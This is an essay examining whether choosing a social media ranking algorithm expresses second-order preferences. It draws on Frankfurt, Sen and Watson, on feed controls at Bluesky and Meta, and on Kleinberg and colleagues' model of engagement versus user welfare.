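# Choosing a ranking algorithm as an expression of second-order preferences

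## What it means to choose a ranking algorithm

Social media services such as Instagram, TikTok and Bluesky show each user a feed, an ordered list of posts. A ranking algorithm is the rule that determines which posts appear in the feed and in what order. On the largest services, the company writes this rule and relies mostly on records of what people have clicked and watched. In the last few years, several companies have begun to let users adjust or replace the rule. Some researchers and designers think that this choice, unlike clicks, carries information about what people want once they have thought about it, including which of their own wants they would rather be without.

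Suppose a woman spends half an hour most evenings watching clips of strangers screaming at each other. One Sunday she opens the settings and switches to a feed that has none. The company now has conflicting evidence about her. Weeks of viewing indicate that she likes the clips, or at least that she will stay for them. The switch, which took a few seconds, indicates that she would rather not see them. Which should guide the system? There is far more viewing, and she gave up part of her evenings for it. She switched only once, perhaps in a bad mood, and may switch back by Tuesday. But she was considering the feed as a whole only when she switched.

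### From millions of posts to one feed

Companies keep their ranking algorithms secret, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual four-stage procedure from company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. In the moderation stage, automated filters remove posts that break the law or the service's policies, or flag them for a lower position. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining posts, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each of these posts and sorts them from highest to lowest. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole so that one author or one quarrel does not fill the screen. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalizes successive posts from the same author.

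The score matters most here. Its core is a weighted sum of predictions about engagement, which means recorded behavior inside a feed: clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Machine-learning models trained on past behavior estimate how likely this user is to like this post, to comment on it, and so on. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces the simplified formula that Thorburn and colleagues give, where Pr stands for probability and dwell time is the time a user spends looking at a post:

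Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Suppose either a shouting clip or a calm explainer about a housing bill could go at the top of the woman's feed. The predictions below are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

| Term | Weight | Clip: prediction | Clip: points | Explainer: prediction | Explainer: points |
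|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **1.58** | | **1.35** |

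The clip ranks above the explainer, even though she is slightly more likely to "like" the explainer and the clip loses 1.20 points for poor quality and clickbait. Thorburn and colleagues insist, because of such deductions, that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. Still, no term in the sum represents whether she will be glad she watched.

Economists would call the preference that the system infers from her viewing a revealed preference, because it comes from what she does. Companies also collect stated preferences, which people report when asked. Meta asks a random sample of people watching Facebook's short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?", and uses their answers, on a five-point scale, in its ranking, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

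Choosing a ranking algorithm is both an action that affects what a person sees next and an instruction to the service. It differs from both a click and a survey answer about a video because she is choosing a rule for posts she has not yet seen.

### Four acts that go by the same name

Products that advertise control over "your algorithm" offer very different amounts of it.

The simplest way to choose a ranking algorithm is to switch between feeds that the service supplies. *A complete guide to Bluesky* (Suder, 2024, last updated August 2026) explains that people on Bluesky, a social network with about 45 million users, can keep Discover, a feed that an algorithm personalizes, or remove it and make the chronological Following feed their main one. Facebook has a tab that puts the newest posts first, according to Meta's account of how the site ranks content, and The Markup reports that the European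 Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one algorithm that does not use people's behavior. The user must accept or reject each feed as a whole, so someone who moves to a chronological feed to escape the shouting also loses everything else the ranking did for her, such as finding good posts by people she does not follow.

Bluesky also lets people add feeds that others have built. Such feeds are a form of middleware, the scholarly term for third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content on the user's behalf. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) regard Bluesky's custom feeds, introduced in 2023, as the first large-scale case of middleware for ranking. Creators have made more than 100,000 of them, mostly with outside tools because the Bluesky app has no feed builder. Many do little more than collect posts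 containing certain keywords. According to Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023), new users start with a few default feeds and can swap them for any of the others.

People who leave the company's algorithm can still choose one based on engagement. One of the best-liked custom feeds, For You, finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked. Willison (2026) reports that its creator runs it from a gaming PC in his living room for about $30 a month. It headed the weekly table of newly liked feeds in bskycheck's *Top Bluesky Custom Feeds This Week*. A person who adds For You has chosen a ranking algorithm that works from recorded behavior.

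A user can go further and set the algorithm's weights. Jonathan Stray, one of the three researchers who described the four-stage procedure, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University have built MySky, a Bluesky feed with sliders. Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, put its audience at more than 60,000 people a day. One set of sliders controls where posts come from. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show settings that draw 30 percent of the feed from accounts the user follows, 20 percent from posts those accounts liked, 25 percent from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25 percent from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. A second set controls how posts are scored. "Engaging" and "Constructive" each start at 0.50, and "Constructive" measures such things as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect,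 according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. A user can turn "Engaging" down and rank posts mainly by their character.

Small changes of this sort can have large effects. In the invented example above, halving the weight on dwell time reverses the order, with the explainer now scoring 0.75 and the clip 0.58. The user sets how much weight constructiveness gets, but MySky's designers decide how it is measured.

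The last act is describing the wanted feed in ordinary words, and the products differ most here. Attie, an app from Bluesky, lets people build an entire custom feed by typing instructions to a chatbot (Sarah Perez, *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*). Meta's tools are more limited. Since June 2026, Threads users have been able to ask privately for more or less of a topic through a setting named Your Algo, and each request lapses after one, three or seven days (Ammon News, *Social media’s next evolution*, 2026). Instagram users edit a list of topics that the system has drawn up from their activity in the app (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, 2026). In October, Facebook added a chatbot prompt that lets users add and remove interests for its main feed and short videos (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*,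 2026).

These Meta controls and TikTok's topic sliders adjust the subject matter within a ranking that is still based on engagement. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes models that help select content "you're most likely to engage with", and none of the controls lets users adjust that goal. If the woman tells Instagram to show her fewer street fights, the system can remove them and fill the gap with whatever else she is most likely to stay for, perhaps celebrity feuds. This changes the topic, but her complaint may have been about how strongly the feed holds her attention. So when a company reports that its users have "chosen their algorithm", it matters a good deal which of the four acts they performed.

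### The claim under test

The strongest version of the claim is that people who choose a ranking algorithm are judging their feed as a whole rather than post by post, so their choice shows which of their wants they endorse. On this view, engagement data cannot show which wants people endorse, no matter how much a company collects, so a system meant to serve its users should follow their choice of algorithm when it conflicts with their engagement.

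Brown comes closest to arguing all of this. He starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it, which is a second-order preference. He argues against ranking by engagement because viewing time reveals little about why someone watched. Someone might skip one video and stay on the next for twelve seconds because she enjoyed it and wants more, because it caught her eye even though she thinks it a waste of time, because she hated it, or because her spouse was talking and she had looked away from the screen. A system that uses only behavior can't tell these cases apart. Brown concludes that today's systems frustrate second-order preferences by design, and that a better one would almost have to ask users what they want it to recommend.

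That conclusion supports asking users what they want, whatever the method. Brown lists surveys, a choice between feeds, and conversation with a chatbot as ways to ask. His argument gives no reason to think that picking an algorithm works better than answering a good questionnaire.

Other advocates of algorithm choice object to different things about the platforms. Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, described attention as "an invaluable resource" in *Algorithmic choice* (2023), the post that set out Bluesky's plans, and proposed a marketplace where outside developers could offer users new algorithms. Martin Kleppmann and the Bluesky team, in a paper excerpted in *Algorithmic Freedom*, accept algorithms as such but object to opaque, centrally controlled ones that take away users' agency and put engagement above everything else. In 2021, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued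 for middleware with the example, which Brown quotes, of a filter from a nonprofit coalition of universities that would vouch for the reliability of sources. Even Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, concedes part of the complaint. In a post that appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, he wrote that "our sense of agency gets smaller" as software gets better at prediction.

These arguments are about who should have power over attention. They could all be right even if people picked their feeds on a whim, much as the case for letting people choose their own newspaper doesn't depend on their choosing wisely. The claim about second-order preferences is narrower and needs separate evidence. It involves three questions, and the answer could be yes to one and no to another.

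The choice may not express a reflective preference, meaning what someone wants after informed and unhurried thought. The woman may have switched feeds because she had come to dislike how the clips affected her evenings. She may also have switched because a friend mentioned the new feed, or because a button appeared and she pressed it. A momentary wish typed into a box can be as unreflective as a click, and some controls seem to invite such wishes. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt "within the same session to reflect what matters to you right now".

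Even if a user has a considered preference, her choice of algorithm may not convey it accurately. She might want less rage but as much politics as before, when the only available control removes politics. She might add a feed that is described as calm but that its creator stopped maintaining months ago. Or she might struggle to put what she wants into words, a difficulty that Zhou and colleagues raise about every tool that asks users to configure their own feeds.

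If a company could have predicted her switch to the calmer feed from her viewing alone, it learns nothing new from the switch. The line between choices and engagement as evidence is already blurring, since the predictions that Meta lists for Instagram include how likely a user is to tap "Interested" when the app offers the option. Many people also never touch the controls. Brown acknowledges this, citing earlier work by Stray and others, but replies that the finding concerns buttons such as "See fewer posts like this" and may not carry over to middleware or chatbots. When a user makes no choice, the company has only her behavior to go on. Even when she chooses a feed, her choice is a coarse instruction, because the company still has to rank the posts within the calmer feed and her Sunday switch offers little help with that.

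## What a second-order preference is and when choosing a feed expresses one

Someone who wants to watch clips of strangers screaming at each other has a first-order preference. If they also wish the clips didn't appeal to them, that wish is a second-order preference. The distinction comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which uses it to explain how persons differ from other animals. Other animals have desires and make choices, and some appear to deliberate, but Frankfurt thought that only humans seem to want to have different desires.

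### The unwilling addict

Frankfurt imagines two men with the same addiction to a narcotic, both of whom always give in. One hates being addicted. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls this last want a second-order volition, meaning a want that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves him to act. Because he has this volition, the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will, even though he is satisfying a desire of his own. The other man may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton. Frankfurt later adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it faded.

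All three men give in to the same craving, so nobody could tell them apart by counting doses. Similarly, viewing time wouldn't reveal how three people feel about their habit if each watches half an hour of shouting clips a night. This comparison assumes only that people can share a habit and have different attitudes to it, so it holds whether or not feeds are addictive.

Frankfurt also describes someone who wants a desire without wanting to act on it. A physician who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, to understand them better, while making sure he could never satisfy the craving. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. This matters for feeds because nobody can have a second-order volition without already having the desire it favors. Someone who wants her curiosity about physics, rather than her taste for gossip, to guide her choices must already have some curiosity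 about physics. If physics bores her, she can still wish that it interested her, but she then has only the second-order desire.

A second-order preference need not be a considered one. Frankfurt allows, in a footnote, that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. A considered preference can also be first-order. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. A man who discovers a feed of local transport news and picks it because he commutes by bus may meet all three conditions without thinking about his own desires. Anyone who says that algorithm choice shows what people want on reflection, including which desires they endorse, is therefore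 making two claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

### Guilty pleasures and guilty hatreds

The economist Amartya Sen arrived at a similar idea by criticizing his own discipline. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he observed that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent his welfare, summarize his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually chooses. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

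Sen proposed that people can also rank whole rankings, and he called the result a meta-ranking. Suppose a feed contains shouting clips, gossip and science, which a user could rank in six ways. A user who prefers them in that order might think it best to have the reverse order, but still consider gossip, science, clips an improvement. A meta-ranking can include this intermediate improvement, whereas Frankfurt's addict only chooses between two desires.

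Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply this thinking to recommendation in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They call a second-order preference a "meta-preference" and sort the possibilities into a two-by-two table. The feed examples here are invented.

| | He likes the content | He dislikes the content |
|---|---|---|
| **He likes having this taste** | Righteous pleasure: he enjoys long videos about repairing clocks and is glad that he does | Righteous hatred: he can't stand videos that mock strangers and is glad that he can't |
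| **He dislikes having this taste** | Guilty pleasure: he enjoys celebrity feuds and wishes he didn't | Guilty hatred: he finds posts about the city council dull and wishes he didn't |

Engagement shows, at best, whether he likes the content. He will probably spend a long time on the clocks and the feuds, and skip the mockery and the council. A system that follows his viewing time will therefore show him more clocks and less mockery, which suits him. But it will also show him more feuds and less of the council, which caters to tastes he would rather not have.

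Disliking a taste is different from wanting to lose it. Ashton and Franklin distinguish how a person views a taste now from whether they want to have it in future, and call the latter a conative preference. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that use them. But a man can be a little ashamed of loving celebrity feuds and still be sorry if they stopped amusing him. If he tells a service that the feuds are a guilty pleasure, he hasn't yet asked it to stop showing them.

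### Brown's argument from authenticity

Brown bases his case against engagement-based ranking on authenticity, or being true to oneself. He calls one part of authenticity volitional alignment, meaning that people are authentic to the extent that they act on desires they reflectively endorse. He gives the example of a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents but really wants to paint. She wants to practice law enough to do it every day, but she doesn't endorse that want. Brown argues that giving in to such wants, even for years, is a way of not being oneself, because second-order desires make us who we really are even when we fail to act on them.

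Brown's doubts about viewing time are part of a broader point he takes from Sen, that an observer can't tell from people's behavior whether they endorse it. A man lighting a cigarette may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed that he bought another pack. Sen thought that learning what people prefer takes "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion". Brown agrees, and so concludes that recommenders, which rely mainly on behavior, frustrate second-order preferences by design.

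That conclusion goes further than his premises allow. A system that can't detect which tastes a man endorses will still serve the endorsed ones whenever they also hold his attention, as the clock videos do. To show that engagement-based ranking frustrates second-order preferences rather than merely ignores them, Brown needs to add that people often linger on things they would rather not want. He cites some evidence for this, an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and were still using them in the final weeks. These people evidently wanted to use their phones less, but that doesn't show they disowned their taste for what was on them, just as someone who stops at two glasses of wine may be content to like wine.

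Brown does establish that a company that cares about second-order preferences has to look beyond engagement. His account also gives a reason for user control. If acting on desires one endorses is part of being oneself, then a setting that lets the lawyer replace courtroom gossip with painting tutorials does her some good, even if the company learns nothing from her choice.

The replacement may not be good evidence of what she endorses. Changing a setting is also behavior, so Brown's doubts about behavior apply here too. Surveys are one alternative, but he says they will help only if companies ask the right questions, users answer often enough, and the answers change the ranking.

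### One switch, four readings

A ranking algorithm determines the order in which a person sees posts. Sen's rankings describe what she wants, so choosing an algorithm is not the same as choosing among rankings in his sense. A student with an exam on Friday can put science at the top of her feed and still be content to prefer gossip. A choice is not second-order just because it sets a rule for many posts instead of reacting to one.

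Suppose Ana, Ruth, Joan and Mina all replace their default feed with a science feed on the same evening. The company's records of the four switches are identical.

Ana has been reading about a new telescope and wants to see more posts about it. Her preference is about posts, and she has no particular view of her own tastes.

Ruth likes science and also likes shouting clips. She knows that if both are on her screen at eleven at night, she will watch the clips, so she switches feeds to prevent this. This is a second-order volition in Frankfurt's sense, because she has both desires and wants one of them to determine what she watches. She need not be ashamed of the other desire, and may happily watch the clips on Saturday afternoon.

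Joan finds science boring but hopes that a month of it will make her interested. Like the mushroom-hater, she has a second-order desire about her future tastes, but she does not yet have an interest in science to endorse.

Mina wants her colleagues to think of her as someone who reads about science. Her desire is first-order, and its object is her reputation.

Mina's case can be hard to recognize in oneself, because a person may want to impress herself as well as others. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes a student who is jealous of a rival's grade but decides to side with his own wish to congratulate the rival. On Peeters's reading, the student does this partly because he wants other people, and himself, to see him as a good person. Mina could likewise tell a survey, sincerely, that she wants to become a science reader, when what she enjoys is the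 thought of being one.

| | What she wants | Second-order? | Evidence that would support this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Science posts | No | She doesn't mind whether the old feed stays available, and leaves without regret if the posts are poor |
| Ruth | To keep the clips from winning at night | Yes | She also hides the old feed, and wouldn't bother if she trusted herself to stop |
| Joan | To become interested in science | Yes | She persists through posts that bore her and thinks of giving up as a failure |
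| Mina | To be seen as a science reader | No | She loses interest in the feed if nobody will know about it |

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, lectures he gave at Stanford in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) says that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it. People who care treat a fading desire as a lapse and try to revive it. Ana would just read something else if she lost interest in a subject for a week. If Joan does come to like science, how she responds to such a week will be better evidence of a second-order preference than her original switch was.

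None of this evidence is conclusive, since Ana might also hide the old feed just to tidy her screen. Asking users directly would help. "Would you still want this feed if you could always stop watching when you meant to?" separates Ruth from Ana, and "Would you choose it if nobody could ever find out?" should separate Mina from everyone else, if she answers honestly. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a service could tell a user what it has inferred, for example that she likes 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that fits her preferences more broadly. After a switch, it could ask what she hoped the new feed would do.

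Her answer could still be wrong. Frankfurt thought people could be as ambivalent and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about their first-order ones. A real user may also resemble Ana, Ruth and Mina all at once. Even so, switching feeds, explaining why and hiding the old feed are together decent evidence of a second-order preference, though a user could switch without having one.

### Should the higher-order want win?

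Establishing that Ruth's switch expresses a second-order volition may not settle whether the company should side with it against her viewing history. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, denied that a desire gains authority just by being about another desire. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, he argued, so bringing them into a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". If Ruth's liking for the clips isn't fully her own until a second-order desire approves it, it is hard to see why the second-order desire doesn't need approval from a third-order one, and so on without end.

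Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In his 1971 essay, he says that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary because he thought Frankfurt was simply refusing to allow further questions.

Watson himself proposed distinguishing wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. People deciding what to do usually start by asking which action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires should win, though answering the first question gives them a view on the second.

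This changes which of the four switches deserves most respect. If Ana chose the science feed because she judged that science was worth her evening, her choice is first-order and has as much authority as Watson thinks a choice can have. Joan's choice may have less authority. Watson points out that upbringing can leave people with attitudes they don't endorse on reflection, such as an aversion to divorce that persists when they see no reason to stay married. Joan's wish to like science could be such an attitude if her teachers taught her to look down on gossip and she has never asked whether they were right.

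Frankfurt tried for decades to answer Watson. According to Peeters, Frankfurt conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and offered a comparison with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures and checked the result could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once the results agree and she has no reason to expect the next check to differ. In the same way, a person can stop questioning her desires once she has no remaining conflict or doubt about them. In the Stanford lectures, Frankfurt calls such a person wholehearted, meaning that she acts on the desire she wants to act on and none of her higher-order desires conflicts with it.

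The comparison makes it reasonable to stop somewhere, but the later theory supports algorithm choice less than the original did. In the later theory, identifying with a desire means willingly accepting it, and Frankfurt says that people may do this "in weary resignation" as well as with approval. The philosopher Richard Holton likewise stresses in his MIT lecture notes, *Identification*, that one can identify with a desire without approving of it or thinking it important. Frankfurt regards such acceptance as people's normal condition. So a man who watches celebrity feuds every night and shrugs about it may well have accepted the taste as his own, and a company that shows him more feuds is not acting against his will.

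A wholehearted choice can also be trivial. Frankfurt's example is flicking away a crumb, which a person may be quite willing to do without caring about it, and some people no doubt switch feeds the same way. If Ruth goes back and forth between science and clips for months, she isn't wholehearted about either, and the theory doesn't settle which the company should show her. She may not need to resolve the conflict. Feldman and Hazlett (*In Defense of Ambivalence*) reject wholeheartedness as an ideal because they think being torn sometimes adds to a person's well-being.

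A more practical reason to heed second-order preferences is that they may last longer. Ashton and Franklin, citing the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, hold that these meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. If they are right, a second-order preference is a better guide to what she will say she wants next month. But a stable preference can still be mistaken, and short-lived pleasures still have value.

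Watson emphasized judgment, but he also took such pleasures seriously. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would feel a loss if tasteless capsules nourished them and took away their hunger. He thought that activities driven by appetite "may well constitute for a person the most worth-while aspects of his life". A person might laugh every evening at videos of dogs falling off sofas without having thought about whether she endorses watching them, and this may be the best ten minutes of her day. If she removed everything from her feed that she couldn't defend to a friend, she might feel a similar loss.

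Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, raise a related doubt about deferring to what people would want after calm reflection. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and preferring the calm self's verdict is already a second-order view that they may not share. Franklin and colleagues think that second-order preferences matter a great deal, but that a weak one should not automatically override a strong first-order one. The company would therefore need to know how strongly each woman holds the preference behind her switch, and it can't learn that from the switch either. If Joan only faintly wishes that she liked science, and gossip is what she most looks forward to after work, the company would not be helping her if it took her one switch as a reason to remove the gossip from everything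 else it shows her.

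## Why time spent on a feed can hide what its user wants

In Brown's example, a user skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. What to recommend next depends on which of six possible explanations for this behavior is correct.

| Why she stayed for twelve seconds | What she would like next |
|---|---|
| She enjoys videos of this kind | More of them |
| It caught her eye | Either kind; she has no preference |
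| It caught her eye, and she thinks such videos a waste of time | More of the kind she skipped |
| It caught her eye, and she thinks both kinds a waste of time | Something else |
| Her spouse spoke to her and she stopped scrolling | Unknown, since she wasn't watching |
| She hated it | Nothing like it |

A single log entry can't separate these cases, but more data would help with some of them. Spouses interrupt roughly at random, so the interruptions should average out over hundreds of videos. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that viewing time also depends on a video's length, but engineers have several ways to correct for that. The cases where a video catches her eye are harder. If a certain kind of video reliably holds her attention and she reliably thinks it a waste of time, another thousand views will only strengthen the system's prediction that she will watch. The same problem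 arises with whole sessions.

### A model of a user who stays too long

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away. The company in the paper's model also means well. It wants its users to be happy and has no interest in advertising money, so any harm comes from its assumption that people want whatever they consume.

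The user has two decision-makers inside her. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time an item takes, such as sleep.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. A high q means that her interest lasts.
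- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has a wanted part followed by an unwanted part. In the wanted part she sees one item, then another with probability q, and so on, which comes to 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each is worth v − W to her. The unwanted part starts when system 2 has had enough. She can leave as soon as an item fails to appeal to system 1, but until then she keeps watching, for p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) further items on average. These are worth nothing to system 2, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives the expected utility of a visit, S, and its expected length in items, T:

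S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 keeps her away and both are zero.

In this example, Ruth likes science and also clips of people shouting, and W = 1 and v = 1.5. The numbers for the two feeds are invented.

| | Clips feed | Science feed |
|---|---|---|
| q (how long interest lasts) | 0.8 | 0.864 |
| p (pull of impulse) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wanted items | 5 | 7.33 |
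| Unwanted items | 2.33 | 0 |
| **Length of visit, T** | **7.33** | **7.33** |
| **Utility of visit, S** | **0.17** | **3.67** |

Ruth stays equally long on both feeds, but a visit to the science feed is worth 22 times as much to her. She could act on that difference if she chose between them in advance. A company that ranks by average session length would have no reason to prefer either.

Examining individual sessions might work better. In the model, 6 percent of visits to the clips feed would end after one item, compared with 14 percent on the science feed. But this method can't distinguish lasting interest from strong impulse, because swapping q and p changes neither T nor the distribution of session lengths. For example, if v is raised to 3, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.7 is worth 7.67 a visit and one with q = 0.7 and p = 0.8 is worth 2.67, yet sessions of any given length are equally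 common on both.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in that reorders posts for the user's benefit would have to favor whatever engages her if her behavior were its only data. So moving the ranking from a platform to an independent developer doesn't by itself produce better evidence of what people want.

### Why users quit when engagement is highest

Now suppose the company makes the clips harder to stop watching and changes nothing else. With q at 0.8 and v at 1.5, the results are as follows.

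| p | Length of visit, T | Utility of visit, S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Each unwanted item adds one to the length of Ruth's visit and lowers her utility by W. Raising p therefore increases engagement until a visit is worth no more to her than staying away, and raising it any further makes her quit. Engagement is highest when her utility is zero, because if she had any left, the company could raise p a little more and keep her for longer.

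The company sees a run of successful tests and then a sudden loss. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. On a real service the loss would be more gradual, since people have different alternatives and would reach their limits at different times. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), written at Meta, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues also object that nobody's visits are all or nothing. In their model, people visit more or less often depending on how satisfied they are.

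### When engagement is a good guide

If p is zero, Ruth stays only as long as she wants to. When a science feed holds her interest for longer, her sessions get longer and she gets more utility, so the company would be right to treat the extra time as a good sign.

Moreishness can help her too, if it comes with better content. Suppose livelier editing makes science videos harder to stop watching but also more enjoyable, so that v = 1.5 + p, and q is 0.8. As p rises from 0 to about 0.55, the length of a visit goes from 5 items to 6.2 and its utility from 2.5 to about 4. Beyond that point, further increases in p lower her utility, because the extra unwanted items reduce it by more than the better videos raise it. Engagement keeps rising until p passes 0.87, when she quits. Engagement is therefore a good guide for the company's improvements only until p reaches about 0.55.

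Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly best for the user when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.05, every kind of content has an average value within 0.02 of 1.5, and the feed that is best for Ruth keeps her for five items and is worth 2.5 to her. Their formula implies that she would lose at most 0.28 in value if the company gave her the most engaging feed instead.

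The condition about equal value matters because engagement can mislead even when impulse plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap might watch five mediocre videos (v = 1.5, q = 0.8) when two good ones would have been enough (v = 3, q = 0.5). The longer series gets more engagement but is worth only 2.5 to her, compared with 4 for the shorter one.

Evidence from real platforms also counts against dismissing engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. In the model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so a drop in visits suggests that the usual ranking gave people something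 they valued. It is unclear how much of that value came from ranking by engagement, because the usual ranking included many other terms, such as penalties for clickbait. A return visit also shows only that S was above zero, which is true of the clips feed too.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments that separate short-term from long-term effects. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active overall. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, then recovered, and by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. These results are what one would expect if poor content lengthens sessions immediately but discourages visits only later. The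 model does not include this delay, because its users know from the start what a visit is worth.

### What the model takes for granted

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones and that system 1 only gets in the way. S therefore leaves out any fun Ruth has in the unwanted part of a session. Anyone who doubts, as Franklin and colleagues do, that system 2 should always prevail will also doubt that S measures everything that matters.

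S measures whether a visit was a good use of the user's time, so it doesn't represent second-order preferences either. A man who is content with his love of celebrity feuds can mean to watch five videos about them and end up watching seven. The model therefore gives a reason to distrust engagement as a measure of what users want, even when they don't disown their tastes.

The division into two systems is a simplification, and some psychologists reject it. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, favor a theory in which self-control is a single weighing of reward, effort and the alternatives. The formulas need only the weaker assumption that people often continue after they would have preferred to stop, which their study supports. For a week, 21 people, mostly undergraduates, answered questions after a total of 1,445 social media sessions. They rated how much they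 regretted each session and whether they had spent more or less time than intended. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. In an analysis that included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18 and the one for the gap hardly changed.

In the model's terms, people regretted the unwanted part of a session rather than its length. But participants gave both ratings at the same time, so some may have decided they had stayed too long because they already felt regret.

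For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) captured 17 people's phone screens every five seconds so that they didn't have to rely on participants' memory of what they had done. When participants opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else there more than 60 percent of the time. They were most likely to regret looking at comments and at posts that an algorithm had recommended.

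The model also treats items as independent draws from an unchanging supply. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this by arguing that sessions are short compared with the stock of available posts. But the assumption excludes series of clips that each end on a cliffhanger, as well as habits, which might raise p over months of use.

The user must also be able to estimate accurately what an average visit is worth to her, though she needn't know p or q. Suppose p on the clips feed is really 0.75 and Ruth thinks it is 0.5. She expects an average visit to be worth 1.5, but it is actually worth −0.5. She may therefore keep visiting, and the company won't get even the late warning of her quitting.

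### What a company could do with a little more data

Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to keep using engagement data, which is far more plentiful than any alternative. They suggest using small amounts of other evidence to find out where engagement can be trusted.

A company could ask users after a session how happy they are with the time they spent. If changes that lengthen sessions also make users happier with that time, the company can keep optimizing for length. If happiness rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching.

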